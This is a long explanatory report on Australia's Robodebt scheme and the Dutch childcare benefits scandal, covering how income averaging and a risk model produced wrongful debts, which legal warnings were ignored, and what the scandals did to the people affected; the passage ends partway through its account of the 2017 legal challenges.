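# Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as warnings about automated government decisions

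## What was automated in Australia and the Netherlands

Robodebt was a programme through which the Australian government, from 2015 to 2019, claimed back welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. Often its only evidence was a yearly income figure from the tax office, which it spread evenly over the fortnights of the year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that this method gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The government unlawfully recovered more than A$750 million from 380,000 people, according to a news agency report in The New Daily, *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023). The government's own count of victims, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, is more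 than 500,000. The figure of 380,000 covers only people from whom the government took money.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) developed over a longer period. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents and demanded that they repay whole years of benefit, sometimes around €30,000 for a single year. A risk model had selected some of these parents for checks. About 69,000 people later applied for redress, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government notice *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, February 2026).

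Lawyers in Australia's social services department described the faults in writing in 2014, before the scheme began, and lawyers in the Dutch tax authority did so in 2017, well before the practice there ended. Why neither government stopped despite this knowledge is hard to explain, and the answer depends partly on which tasks were done by machines and which by people.

### The two benefits and the offices that ran them

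In Australia, the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it, while the Department of Human Services, since renamed Services Australia, ran the payments through its Centrelink offices. Human Services staff devised Robodebt in late 2014 and early 2015, and the Minister for Social Services took it to the cabinet committee that approves spending, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people involved. The department that wanted the savings was therefore not the one whose lawyers knew the statute best.

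Australian income support goes to people who are out of work, studying, ill or otherwise short of money. The amount depends on what they earn each fortnight, so that a person who earns little or nothing in one fortnight gets help then, whatever happens later in the year. The royal commission explained this in an overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Someone who lives on benefit from July to December and then finds a well-paid job has received the right amount throughout, even if their income for the whole year looks too high for a welfare recipient. Uneven earnings are common among recipients. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points to people without standard full-time hours and particularly to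 students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

By contrast, the Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Parents buy care from a registered centre or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost, depending on their income. They apply with an estimate of the coming year's costs and receive monthly or other advances. The Dutch parliament requested an opinion on the system from the Venice Commission, an advisory body of the Council of Europe. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) notes that almost everyone who applied received advances because the initial check was minimal. Parents must always pay a share themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements.

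A 2005 act moved this benefit from the social services to Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Toeslagen grants, pays and reclaims the benefit, and supervises compliance. It has to pay within eight weeks, before any real check is possible, and reclaims usually follow long after parents have spent the money on care. Parliament chose this design to provide quick service, but it left the system open to abuse and meant that honest parents who made a poor estimate could expect a bill.

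### A parallel timeline

The Australian dates below come mainly from the National Anti-Corruption Commission and the royal commission, and the Dutch dates come mainly from the Venice Commission. The fine and the end of the risk model appear in a research report published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024).

| Year | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A coalition with debt reduction high among its priorities wins the election (September). | A large fraud with housing and healthcare benefits comes to light; the tax authority sets up an anti-fraud team. |
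| 2014–2016 | Human Services devises the scheme; a cabinet committee approves it (March 2015); pilots and a manual version follow; the online version starts in full in September 2016. | The benefits office uses its risk model to select applications for checks by staff. |
| 2017 | After a wave of complaints the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates, and in April does not find the scheme unlawful. | The National Ombudsman criticises the harsh treatment of 232 families (August); the tax authority's chief legal adviser describes serious problems in an internal memo. |
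| 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law (September); the government gives up debts that rest on averaging alone (November). | The highest administrative court abandons the strict reading of the benefits act (23 October). |
| 2020 | The government settles a class action and reduces all debts from averaging to zero. | The benefits office stops the risk model, and the data protection authority finds its use of nationality discriminatory (July); a parliamentary inquiry reports. |
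| 2021–2022 | A new government sets up the royal commission (August 2022). | The cabinet resigns (15 January 2021); the tax authority receives a fine over the model (December 2021). |
| 2023 | The royal commission reports, with 57 recommendations (July). | The period in which parents can apply for redress closes (end of the year). |
| 2026 | The National Anti-Corruption Commission finds serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated (March). | All parents who applied have the result of their full assessment (February). |

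In both countries, an ombudsman reported in 2017, and the central practice continued until October or November 2019. The two ombudsmen reached opposite conclusions, so a favourable report cannot by itself explain the delay.

### Selection, calculation and execution

An agency that wants to recover money can automate three tasks. Selection means choosing whose case to check. Calculation means working out what that person owes. Execution means acting on the result by sending the letter, deducting the debt from current payments, or passing the file to a debt collector.

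Poor selection does limited damage if a fair check follows, although people whom the agency repeatedly singles out face more checks and suspicion. A wrong calculation produces a wrong debt, even for people the agency was right to select. Automatic execution leaves less time to notice either mistake before money changes hands.

For years before Robodebt began, Australia's Department of Human Services had used computers to select people for review. Its data matching compared two agencies' records on the same person to find people whose employers had reported more income than they themselves had declared. Compliance officers then took the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. According to the extracts on barnoldlaw, an officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, require the employer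 to give more exact information. A debt might follow only after this review.

Robodebt used the discrepancy itself as the starting point for a debt. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than forty years to work through at the old pace. Recipients had to explain the difference online, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. If they gave no acceptable explanation, the system calculated the debt by income averaging, which divides annual income evenly across fortnights, and could automatically add a 10 per cent penalty. Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, because recipients had to disprove debts that the agency had never established.

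The department then collected the debts with little or no work by an official. It deducted them from current recipients' benefits. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, debt collectors became involved, and the government could seize their tax refunds. The designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible because the predicted savings depended on it.

The amount of automation changed over the programme's life. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the agency's own staff, lists four versions, beginning with a "manual intervention process". In 2015 officials still handled steps that the Online Compliance Intervention automated in 2016, but they already relied on the tax office's figure when a recipient failed to respond. The faulty rule therefore predated the automated version, which increased the volume of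 cases. After a last trial with around 1,000 recipients, the department began to send 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

In the Netherlands, the main automated task was selecting applications for review. The Venice Commission describes the risk classification model as an algorithm that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, so no one had to specify in advance which combination of traits made an application suspicious. Citizenship was among its many indicators. The benefits office assigned staff to the applications the model classified as risky. According to the report from the Eerste Kamer, an official then examined the case, and the office paid the amount with any adjustment the official thought necessary. In a letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official record of Dutch government publications, a state secretary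 also wrote that staff assessed citizens by hand after the model had selected them.

The ruinous sums came from the all-or-nothing rule rather than the model. Under this reading of the law, a small shortfall in a parent's payments or paperwork meant losing the benefit for the whole year. Officials at the tax authority applied that reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Some parents also came under suspicion without the model. The anti-fraud team of 2013 acted on tips from colleagues about people who might be helping others to commit fraud, and in one investigation of a childminding agency the tax authority unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents. A flawless model would have spared some families a check, but the others could still have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt.

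### Fixed rules, learned scores and the debate on AI

Robodebt followed coded rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the present sense of the word. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who led a technical study for the royal commission, testified that it was "relatively basic" automation whose rules stayed the same until a person changed them, The New Daily reported. The Dutch model used machine learning, and the Venice Commission calls it AI, but it produced a risk score for a narrow purpose and had little in common with the language models that most people now associate with the term.

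Both affairs nevertheless come up regularly in discussions of AI in government, because they are well-documented cases of a state using software to deal with far more citizens than its officials could have handled with care. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes the Dutch model as part of a worldwide move by benefit agencies to automate the search for fraud. On Robodebt, the lawyer Raymond Sun concedes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system" but still considers the commission's proposals relevant to AI regulation. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that simple automation and AI should fall under the same rules. Speed is part of the attraction for governments, and Australia's response to the royal commission promised a legal framework that would keep the "speed, cost and efficiency benefits" of AI and automation,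 as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports. The comparison has limits, though, because neither scheme was a response to an emergency, and Robodebt's central fault was visible in a written rule that government lawyers could criticise before any letters went out, while a learned score may have no such rule for them to read.

### What accountability means here

A working definition of accountability for decisions like these has three parts: someone must give the affected person reasons, someone must be able to reverse the decision, and someone must answer for it if it was wrong. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address much of this. They call for a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how any automated process works, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. They would also let the public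 service commissioner investigate agency heads even after they have left office.

Neither government explained its decisions to the people affected. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the Australian debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong and could hardly contest it. Dutch parents could complain only by phoning a call centre, and the Venice Commission reports signs of internal instructions from 2013 onwards not to help the parents concerned.

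On paper, decisions could be reversed. In Australia, internal reviewers, a tribunal and the courts had that power. But a senior official from the ombudsman's office told the royal commission that Human Services appeared to be bypassing the proper review process, which left complainants without the option of an appeal. The official also said that many welfare recipients lacked the means to go to a tribunal or court. Some Dutch parents went to court and won, but the tax authority appealed and the highest administrative court sided with it.

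Holding people accountable for the decision took longest. The Dutch cabinet resigned fifteen months after the court reversed its position. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings against two former officials more than six years after the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

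## How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

A Robodebt case began with two records of the same person's wages. Centrelink had the earnings the person declared each fortnight while on benefits. The Australian Taxation Office had the total each employer reported, often with employment dates no more exact than the tax year. The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the automated version launched in 2016, could turn a difference between the two records into a debt without any official looking at the case.

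### From a discrepancy to a debt collector

Glenn (2017) investigated the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about federal agencies, and described its steps in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. A computer compared the two records for each person, as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, the earliest for which the department had stored its matches. Where the records differed, the system sent a letter, by post or to the person's account on the government website myGov, in which the department invited the person to go online and confirm or update the employer's figure. The original letters omitted the compliance team's phone number. Staff left it out on purpose to make people respond online, according to the overview chapter of the royal commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

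Anyone who wanted to correct the figure had to enter their earnings for each fortnight, which usually required payslips, some of them six years old. The tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and the department's own website had advised keeping payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and others would not help. Some recipients did not want to ask because they had left the employer on bad terms or were embarrassed to reveal they had been on benefits.

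The system averaged a person's income if they did not reply, left some fortnights blank, or confirmed the employer's figure. The last condition caught people who were trying to cooperate. Glenn describes a casual security guard, "Mr S", who confirmed the tax figure because it was correct for the year and received a debt of A$3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his income.

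The Social Security Act provides for a 10 per cent recovery fee on top of a debt when someone has refused or failed to give information about their income without a reasonable excuse. OCI added the fee automatically if the person had not replied, or had answered that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare income accurately. The July 2016 letters did not mention that people with a reasonable excuse would not have to pay the fee.

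If the person made no arrangement to repay, the system passed the debt to a private collection agency. "Ms G", another of Glenn's cases, said she received her debt notice a few days before giving birth. She emailed the department in November 2016 to ask for an explanation, and an official tried once to reach her. On 2 December the system referred the debt to a collection agency. After she produced payslips, the department cut the debt from A$2,914.20 to A$610.07.

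Many people never saw the first letter because the department sent it to the last address on its files, and some of them had stopped receiving benefits years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the designers had reason to expect that averaging would be the usual outcome. Department figures cited by the royal commission show that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those subject to OCI.

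### A simplified example

The following invented case leaves out most of the real benefit rules. A student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only while she has no work, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight (the free area) without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. Because the student earns nothing in the fortnights she claims, she is entitled to the full payment and receives it.

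Her employer reports A$13,000 for the tax year. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counts A$500 of income in each, even those when she had no job. It subtracts the A$100 free area, halves the remaining A$400 and calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight she was on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the fee, although she actually owes nothing.

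If she had earned and reported A$500 every fortnight, the average would have matched her real earnings and the system would have found no overpayment. Averaging is reliable for people with steady wages, but the possible error grows as earnings become less steady.

The error can also favour the recipient. Suppose someone with the same uneven wages is on benefit all year and reports none of her earnings. Under these rules she should lose A$450 of benefit in each of the 13 fortnights when she worked (assuming her full payment is at least that much), or A$5,850 in all. Averaging produces 26 reductions of A$200, or A$5,200, because it also applies the free area in the fortnights when she earned nothing. Glenn found that averaging had helped some people and overstated the debts of others. When he asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, it replied that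 it had done no modelling.

The student's false debt arises only if her employer did not give the exact dates of her job. With those dates, the system would have spread the A$13,000 over only the fortnights she worked. But employers had to state only the tax year. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case against the government, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and received a student payment for the second. She told the royal commission it was obvious to her that the department had spread her wages over the whole year. Peter Whiteford quotes her evidence in the article that Austaxpolicy republished from The Conversation.

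Few recipients who earned wages had a steady income. Whiteford analysed government data on the payments that accounted for about 91 per cent of the people under review between 2016 and 2019. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the tax year was under 3 per cent for those on youth payments, around 5 per cent for those on unemployment or student payments, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parents. More than 80 per cent of the others had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. These figures suggest that averaging could seldom have produced the right sum except by luck, though they describe people on the payments and so do not give an error rate for the debts.

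Critics at the time spoke of an error rate of about 20 per cent. Glenn objected that this was the share of people who had explained the discrepancy and ended up with no debt, and that it had been about the same under the older manual process. He was right that a request for an explanation is not in itself an error, but the figure leaves out people who had a wrong debt and never replied, and people whose debt was reduced but not cleared. The debt of "Ms D", a casual worker with three employers, fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 after an official looked at her payslips. Five debts in Glenn's case studies totalled about A$16,200 before reassessment and about A$1,200 after it. He drew these cases from complaints, so they are probably worse than average, but the department had no sample of its own to compare them with.

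### Why the fortnight mattered in law

The Social Security Act 1991 ties income support to a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, so an agency that claims a debt needs evidence of what the person earned in the fortnight in question. Dividing an annual total by 26 does not provide that evidence, because the total does not show when the person earned the money.

The method was unlawful even when it gave the right sum, because the department treated an assumption about a person's working pattern as proof of what they had earned, which the Act did not permit. The Federal Court later declared that averaged tax income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

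The penalty had an equally weak basis. To charge it, the department needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. According to the royal commission, internal legal advice seems to have treated the averaged debt itself as evidence of this, using one unsupported inference to prove another. No one appears to have considered which legal power allowed the department to demand information, either. The letters contained phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the department did not issue them under any provision that obliged people to answer. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, therefore describes OCI as an optional process. People could ignore it, but the department would then apply the tax office's figure.

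### The officer's enquiry before Robodebt

The department had investigated differences between its records and the tax office's since 1991. In the years before Robodebt, it found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest because investigating the rest would have cost too much.

Meers and colleagues describe how an officer investigated a selected case. The recipient received a formal notice to produce payslips or similar documents. A current recipient who ignored it could lose the benefit, and a former one risked up to 12 months in prison. The officer could then obtain payroll records from the employer, which showed the income for each fortnight, and entered these figures into a calculation tool.

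Before Robodebt, officers sometimes averaged income too. Internal guidelines allowed this only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and included a warning that the result could be too high or too low. According to the royal commission, recipients had often agreed that the average matched what they had earned. Where they had not, the old practice had the same legal weakness as Robodebt, but it affected only cases in which officers had searched for better evidence and failed to find it, while Robodebt dropped that search.

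### How far automation was to blame

Ministers defended the scheme in early 2017 by insisting that the system had not changed. One could also argue that the technology was not to blame, because averaging was an old practice and people chose the bad rule that the computer only applied.

This argument is partly right. In the manual phase that began in July 2015, staff investigated 100,000 discrepancies using the method the software later applied. The department could therefore raise false debts, and even increase its caseload fivefold, without the software.

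But the department had changed its standard of evidence to make automation possible. Meers and colleagues explain that it decided to accept averaged tax data where it would previously have sought payroll records, because a debt could then arise without an officer's involvement. The scheme's efficiency and scale depended on that decision. The manual phase is a poor guide to what would have happened without automation, because staff were already following a procedure designed for automation.

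The department now wrote to about 20,000 people a week, as many as it had once investigated in a year. The comparison is inexact because a letter only opened a review and did not always lead to a debt. The department expected to make 783,000 assessments in the financial year 2016–17, nearly forty times the old number. OCI was still a small part of its debt work. In 2016, 126,571 people received OCI debt notices, about 8 per cent of all those who received a debt notice from the department that year, though most of the OCI notices went out in the last four months.

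The case for examining so many files was weak even on financial grounds. The royal commission thought the designers had assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must hide a corresponding amount of debt. But a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

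Without the officer, nobody in the process was likely to ask why a student had stopped earning halfway through the year. An officer who read a hundred such files might also have noticed the same mistake recurring. The software also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name across the two records.

The reversed burden of proof made these faults hard to correct. Under the old process, if a recipient could not find payslips, an officer could use legal powers to obtain the employer's records. Under OCI, the recipient had to find the evidence without those powers. "Ms H" had left a job in November 2010 and had told Centrelink this when she claimed benefit, but the tax record showed her working there for the whole year. The system gave her a debt of A$5,874.53. She uploaded bank statements and her employment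 contract, but could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, staff told her this was her responsibility. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

Glenn considered it unreasonable to expect people to collect evidence from several years earlier. Meers and colleagues point out that Australians were used to self-service, having long filed tax returns and reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink online. Those tasks require recent information, which people generally know to keep. But OCI required old records from people who had not been warned to keep them, many of whom no longer dealt with the department.

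The royal commission blamed the people who planned and ran the scheme more than the technology. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it cited a lack of care and skill in the design, suppressed concerns and disregard for the consequences. But automation also mattered. Averaging made the debts wrong, and the wish to automate led the department to stop making enquiries and apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people.

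### Later versions with more staff

The department paused OCI in January 2017 to deal with some of the problems and later resumed it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023), a case study of the scheme as an IT project, lists changes from this period. The letters now included a phone number, and people had 28 days to respond instead of 21. The department accepted bank statements in place of payslips and stopped collecting debts that it was still reviewing internally. Staff handled complex cases. Glenn adds that the department began to use registered post and tried to phone people who had not completed the online process. It also planned to have staff help recipients it had identified as vulnerable.

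Much of the labour that the online system was meant to save returned as work handling enquiries. The royal commission noted that the department had to bring in large numbers of short-term and agency workers to cope with them, and called the online component an "abject failure". Services Australia lists two versions of the scheme after the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), called Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income.

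Services Australia acknowledges that the department still averaged people's annual income under the programme when differences between the two records remained unexplained. The letters introduced in February 2017 included a debt notice for people who had made no contact. A phone call could help someone who had payslips and did not know how to enter them, but it did little for someone whom the department could not reach, or whose former employer had closed, because the department still averaged their income.

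### How many people, debts and dollars

Published totals for Robodebt differ mainly because they count different things. A Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* (2022) reports that about 433,000 people had unlawful debts and that the government sought repayment from about 381,000. The royal commission gives the second figure as the number of people who received refunds. Fewer people received refunds than had debts because some never paid anything.

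| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who received letters | More than 1 million | Clarke and colleagues |
| People with a debt | About 433,000 | *Accountability and justice* |
| Separate debts | 794,000 | Clarke and colleagues |
| Total value of the debts | A$1.73 billion or A$1.751 billion | *Accountability and justice*; Tasmanian Times |
| People who had paid and received refunds | About 381,000 | Tasmanian Times |
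| Money paid by recipients | A$746 million or almost A$752 million | Tasmanian Times; *Accountability and justice* |
| Debts passed to outside collectors | 305,977, worth A$955 million | Clarke and colleagues |

Many people had more than one debt. There were 794,000 debts among 433,000 people, or about 1.8 each. The average was roughly A$2,200 per debt and A$4,000 per person. Debt collectors recovered only about 11 per cent of the value of the debts the department gave them. Clarke and colleagues took the number of debts and the figures on collectors from the royal commission's report.

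The royal commission reports refunds of A$746 million and written-off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Senate committee's account makes clear that the money recipients paid was part of the larger sum, so adding the two figures to get about A$2.5 billion would count that money twice. Recipients therefore paid somewhat less than half of what the department claimed, and about A$1 billion remained unpaid. The small differences between the commission's and the committee's figures may reflect the dates on which officials compiled them.

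The government changed in 2022. That October, according to Clarke and colleagues, the new government cancelled about 124,000 open reviews and another 73,000 cases in which the department had identified a possible debt but had not told the person.

### What it did to recipients

People who could prove that they owed nothing still lost time and peace of mind. Clarke and colleagues write that many reported waiting three to six hours for Centrelink to answer the phone, and that recipients in remote areas had to travel a long way to an office. A favourable answer from the department could also be unreliable. In November 2016 it wrote to Ms H that its review was complete and she didn't need to do anything more. It had sent that letter by mistake, and eight days later a collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full A$5,874.53.

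Others paid money they did not owe. The royal commission had no doubt that this happened to people who lacked the documents or the strength to contest a debt. For those who did owe something, a demand could arrive years after they had spent the benefit, with no clear explanation of how much they owed or why. The commission wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". No one knows how many of the debts would have been worth the cost of recovery once payslips had established the true amount.

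Centrelink's employees were also under strain, because they had to face frightened and angry people and defend debts they could often see were wrong. Their union told a Senate inquiry in 2017 that staff knew the system they were working with was "deeply flawed and unfair".

Some recipients died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Their mothers testified at the royal commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The New Daily (2023) reported that people had blamed the notices for contributing to multiple suicides. These accounts do not establish how many deaths the scheme contributed to, or how much the debt contributed to each. The press carried an account of one young man's suicide in the Australian summer of 2016–17, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts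 from averaged income alone.

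## The warnings about Robodebt, from 2014 to its end in 2019

Government lawyers found the legal fault in Robodebt in late 2014, before the scheme had a budget. The Department of Human Services had described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, and asked for advice. Simon Jordan, a lawyer at Social Services, wrote the opinion, and his colleague Anne Pulford approved it (Greggery, 2023). Justin Greggery, the senior barrister assisting the royal commission, gave this account in a university lecture, *Justice for Robodebt*.

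The two lawyers were rightly concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act, because the Act tied benefits to actual fortnightly income. A policy opinion from the same department rightly added that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times.

### How averaging dropped out of the Cabinet proposal

Kathryn Campbell, the secretary and most senior official of Human Services, and her deputy Malisa Golightly knew of the advice by mid-January 2015. In its final briefing, dated 12 February, the department told ministers that Social Services considered a change in the law necessary. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, authorising the departments to develop the proposal and work on the policy and legislative changes it required.

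By 26 February Human Services had drafted a proposal for the cabinet committee on spending that stated the opposite, that no new legislation was necessary. The draft that went forward did not mention averaging and claimed that the department would assess income as before. Yet the number of planned reviews had not changed, and the forecast savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the proposal no longer included averaging. The committee approved it on 25 March, with the ministers and secretaries of both departments present.

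The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that on 27 February Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials, Kimber and McBride, that the revised plan would not involve averaging. To support this, he removed the reference to averaging from the draft and added a claim that the way income was assessed would not change.

His deception can explain why Social Services dropped its objection at first, but not why the department stayed silent. The anti-corruption commission found that by the day of the committee's meeting, Kimber and McBride could have had no doubt that the plan relied on averaging. They had come to accept Human Services' argument that officers had long averaged income as a last resort and that the new system would do the same in principle. The argument left out that, under the old practice, officers first searched for payslips and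 employer records.

Both commissions accepted that two Human Services officials who worked on the proposal and made this argument, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, honestly believed it. So not everyone who defended the scheme knew it was unlawful. But nobody obtained independent legal advice before the committee met, and the anti-corruption commission thought it very likely that such advice would have prevented approval without a change in the law.

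Officials also had reason to hope that no change to the law was necessary. Greggery notes that the government lacked a majority in the Senate, where many measures from the previous budget had not yet passed, and that the budget timetable left only weeks. To legalise averaging, parliament would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier. The royal commission was certain that this would have met opposition.

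### Staff, the press and the pause of January 2017

Some of the department's own compliance staff also had doubts. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, was uneasy in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing. Human Services launched the online version in 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual phase, and had put off until 2017 user tests of the screens recipients would see. Macdonald adds that other public servants, whom the royal commission did not name, felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the service.

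After the full launch in September 2016, the evidence came from outside the government. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, the umbrella body for welfare charities, wrote to the Minister for Human Services that averaging was inaccurate. It also objected to the automatic penalty, the demand for evidence from years before, the faults of the website and the use of debt collectors without warning. The minister had a list of the main defects within about three months of the launch. By January, many individual cases had appeared in newspapers and on social media.

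Ministers responded by publicly defending the scheme. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had said on television in December, "We will find you, we will track you down". The Goulburn Post reported that the royal commission accused him of using the media to discourage criticism. The commission also found that Christian Porter, then Minister for Social Services, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had.

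Campbell told Human Services staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Colleen Taylor, an employee who knew how the system worked, replied that this was misleading, but according to Greggery, Taylor's reply had practically no effect. The royal commission found that Campbell knew her statement was false.

The department paused the online system in January 2017, but the changes it then made left averaging in place. In the royal commission's view, the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

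Most of the reviews took place under programs that began after the public criticism. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the Online Compliance Intervention before 2017, 681,292 under the program that followed from early 2017, and 247,459 under another from October 2018. The two later programs thus account for 928,751 of the 1,149,190 reviews, or about four in five. Not every review ended in a debt, so the share of unlawful debts from these years may differ. The government that published the comparison had defeated the parties responsible for Robodebt and had an interest in making it, but it took the counts from an exhibit before the royal commission.

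### What the Ombudsman received

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in early January 2017, and lawyers in both departments again faced the question of whether the scheme was legal. At Human Services, the acting secretary told his legal staff to obtain an opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice. Meanwhile, one of the department's lawyers concluded in an email that the Act did not permit averaging to calculate debts. Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, received his advice on 23 January. The outside opinion never arrived, and the royal commission concluded that Campbell, back from leave, had told staff to stop work on the request.

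Social Services went back to Pulford, who had approved the 2014 advice. She now wrote that Human Services could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given a chance to provide information and had not responded. She cited no statute or case for this. The royal commission found that the opinion was wrong and that a more senior official had pressured her.

The department sent the Ombudsman this new opinion without the old one. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials supplied the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the tax office's figure. That was untrue, because the plan had always let them do so. The secretary of Social Services also wrote to the Ombudsman that his department was satisfied the system operated lawfully.

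The Ombudsman therefore knew of the central warning before he reported. The officials' explanation was weak even if believed, because giving people a chance to reply does not make an annual average evidence of what they earned each fortnight. He nevertheless decided not to question the legal basis. His April 2017 report, to which Human Services employees contributed substantially, criticised how the system worked in practice but concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. False statements from Social Services were part of the reason, but he also accepted an unconvincing legal argument from the departments he was investigating.

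Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful whenever journalists, opposition politicians, academics or a Senate committee challenged them. In effect, they were citing the departments' own legal view, which now carried the Ombudsman's authority. His office raised the issue again in 2018. Officials replied that averaging used the best evidence available, and Human Services persuaded the office to leave legality out of its 2019 follow-up report.

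### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

Recipients could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Tribunal members questioned averaging from 2016 onwards, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, an account by a minister in the government that later set up the royal commission. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, gave the first of his five rulings against averaging. On the same day, officials from both departments appeared before a Senate inquiry. Human Services had told the inquiry in a submission that it had not changed how it assessed income.

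Carney held that recipients had no duty to produce payslips to avoid a debt and that averages were not sufficient evidence. According to the Goulburn Post, he told the royal commission that the department normally "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy. The department never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unenforceable.

The law required the secretary of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to the tribunal's decisions. Under an agreement between the departments, Human Services had to refer a decision to Social Services if it thought the tribunal had made a significant legal error, or if publicity was likely. Instead, Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in each case, usually by looking for better evidence, and kept averaging other people's incomes.

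This was possible partly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, citing the royal commission's findings, explains that an appeal to the second level would have made the reasoning public. Without an appeal, a recipient could win and the next person with the same kind of debt would have no way to find out. Even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

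A Federal Court judge, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, later held that the government could have spared many people hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court. Accepting the rulings would have ended the practice, and an appeal could have settled the law. The department did neither, so the legal doubt and the debts remained.

### From a draft opinion to the Federal Court

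In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks set out the legal objection at a national administrative law conference. He had advised Victoria Legal Aid, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, on the same question. Lawyers from both departments were in the audience. Musolino dismissed Hanks's points in her advice to Campbell.

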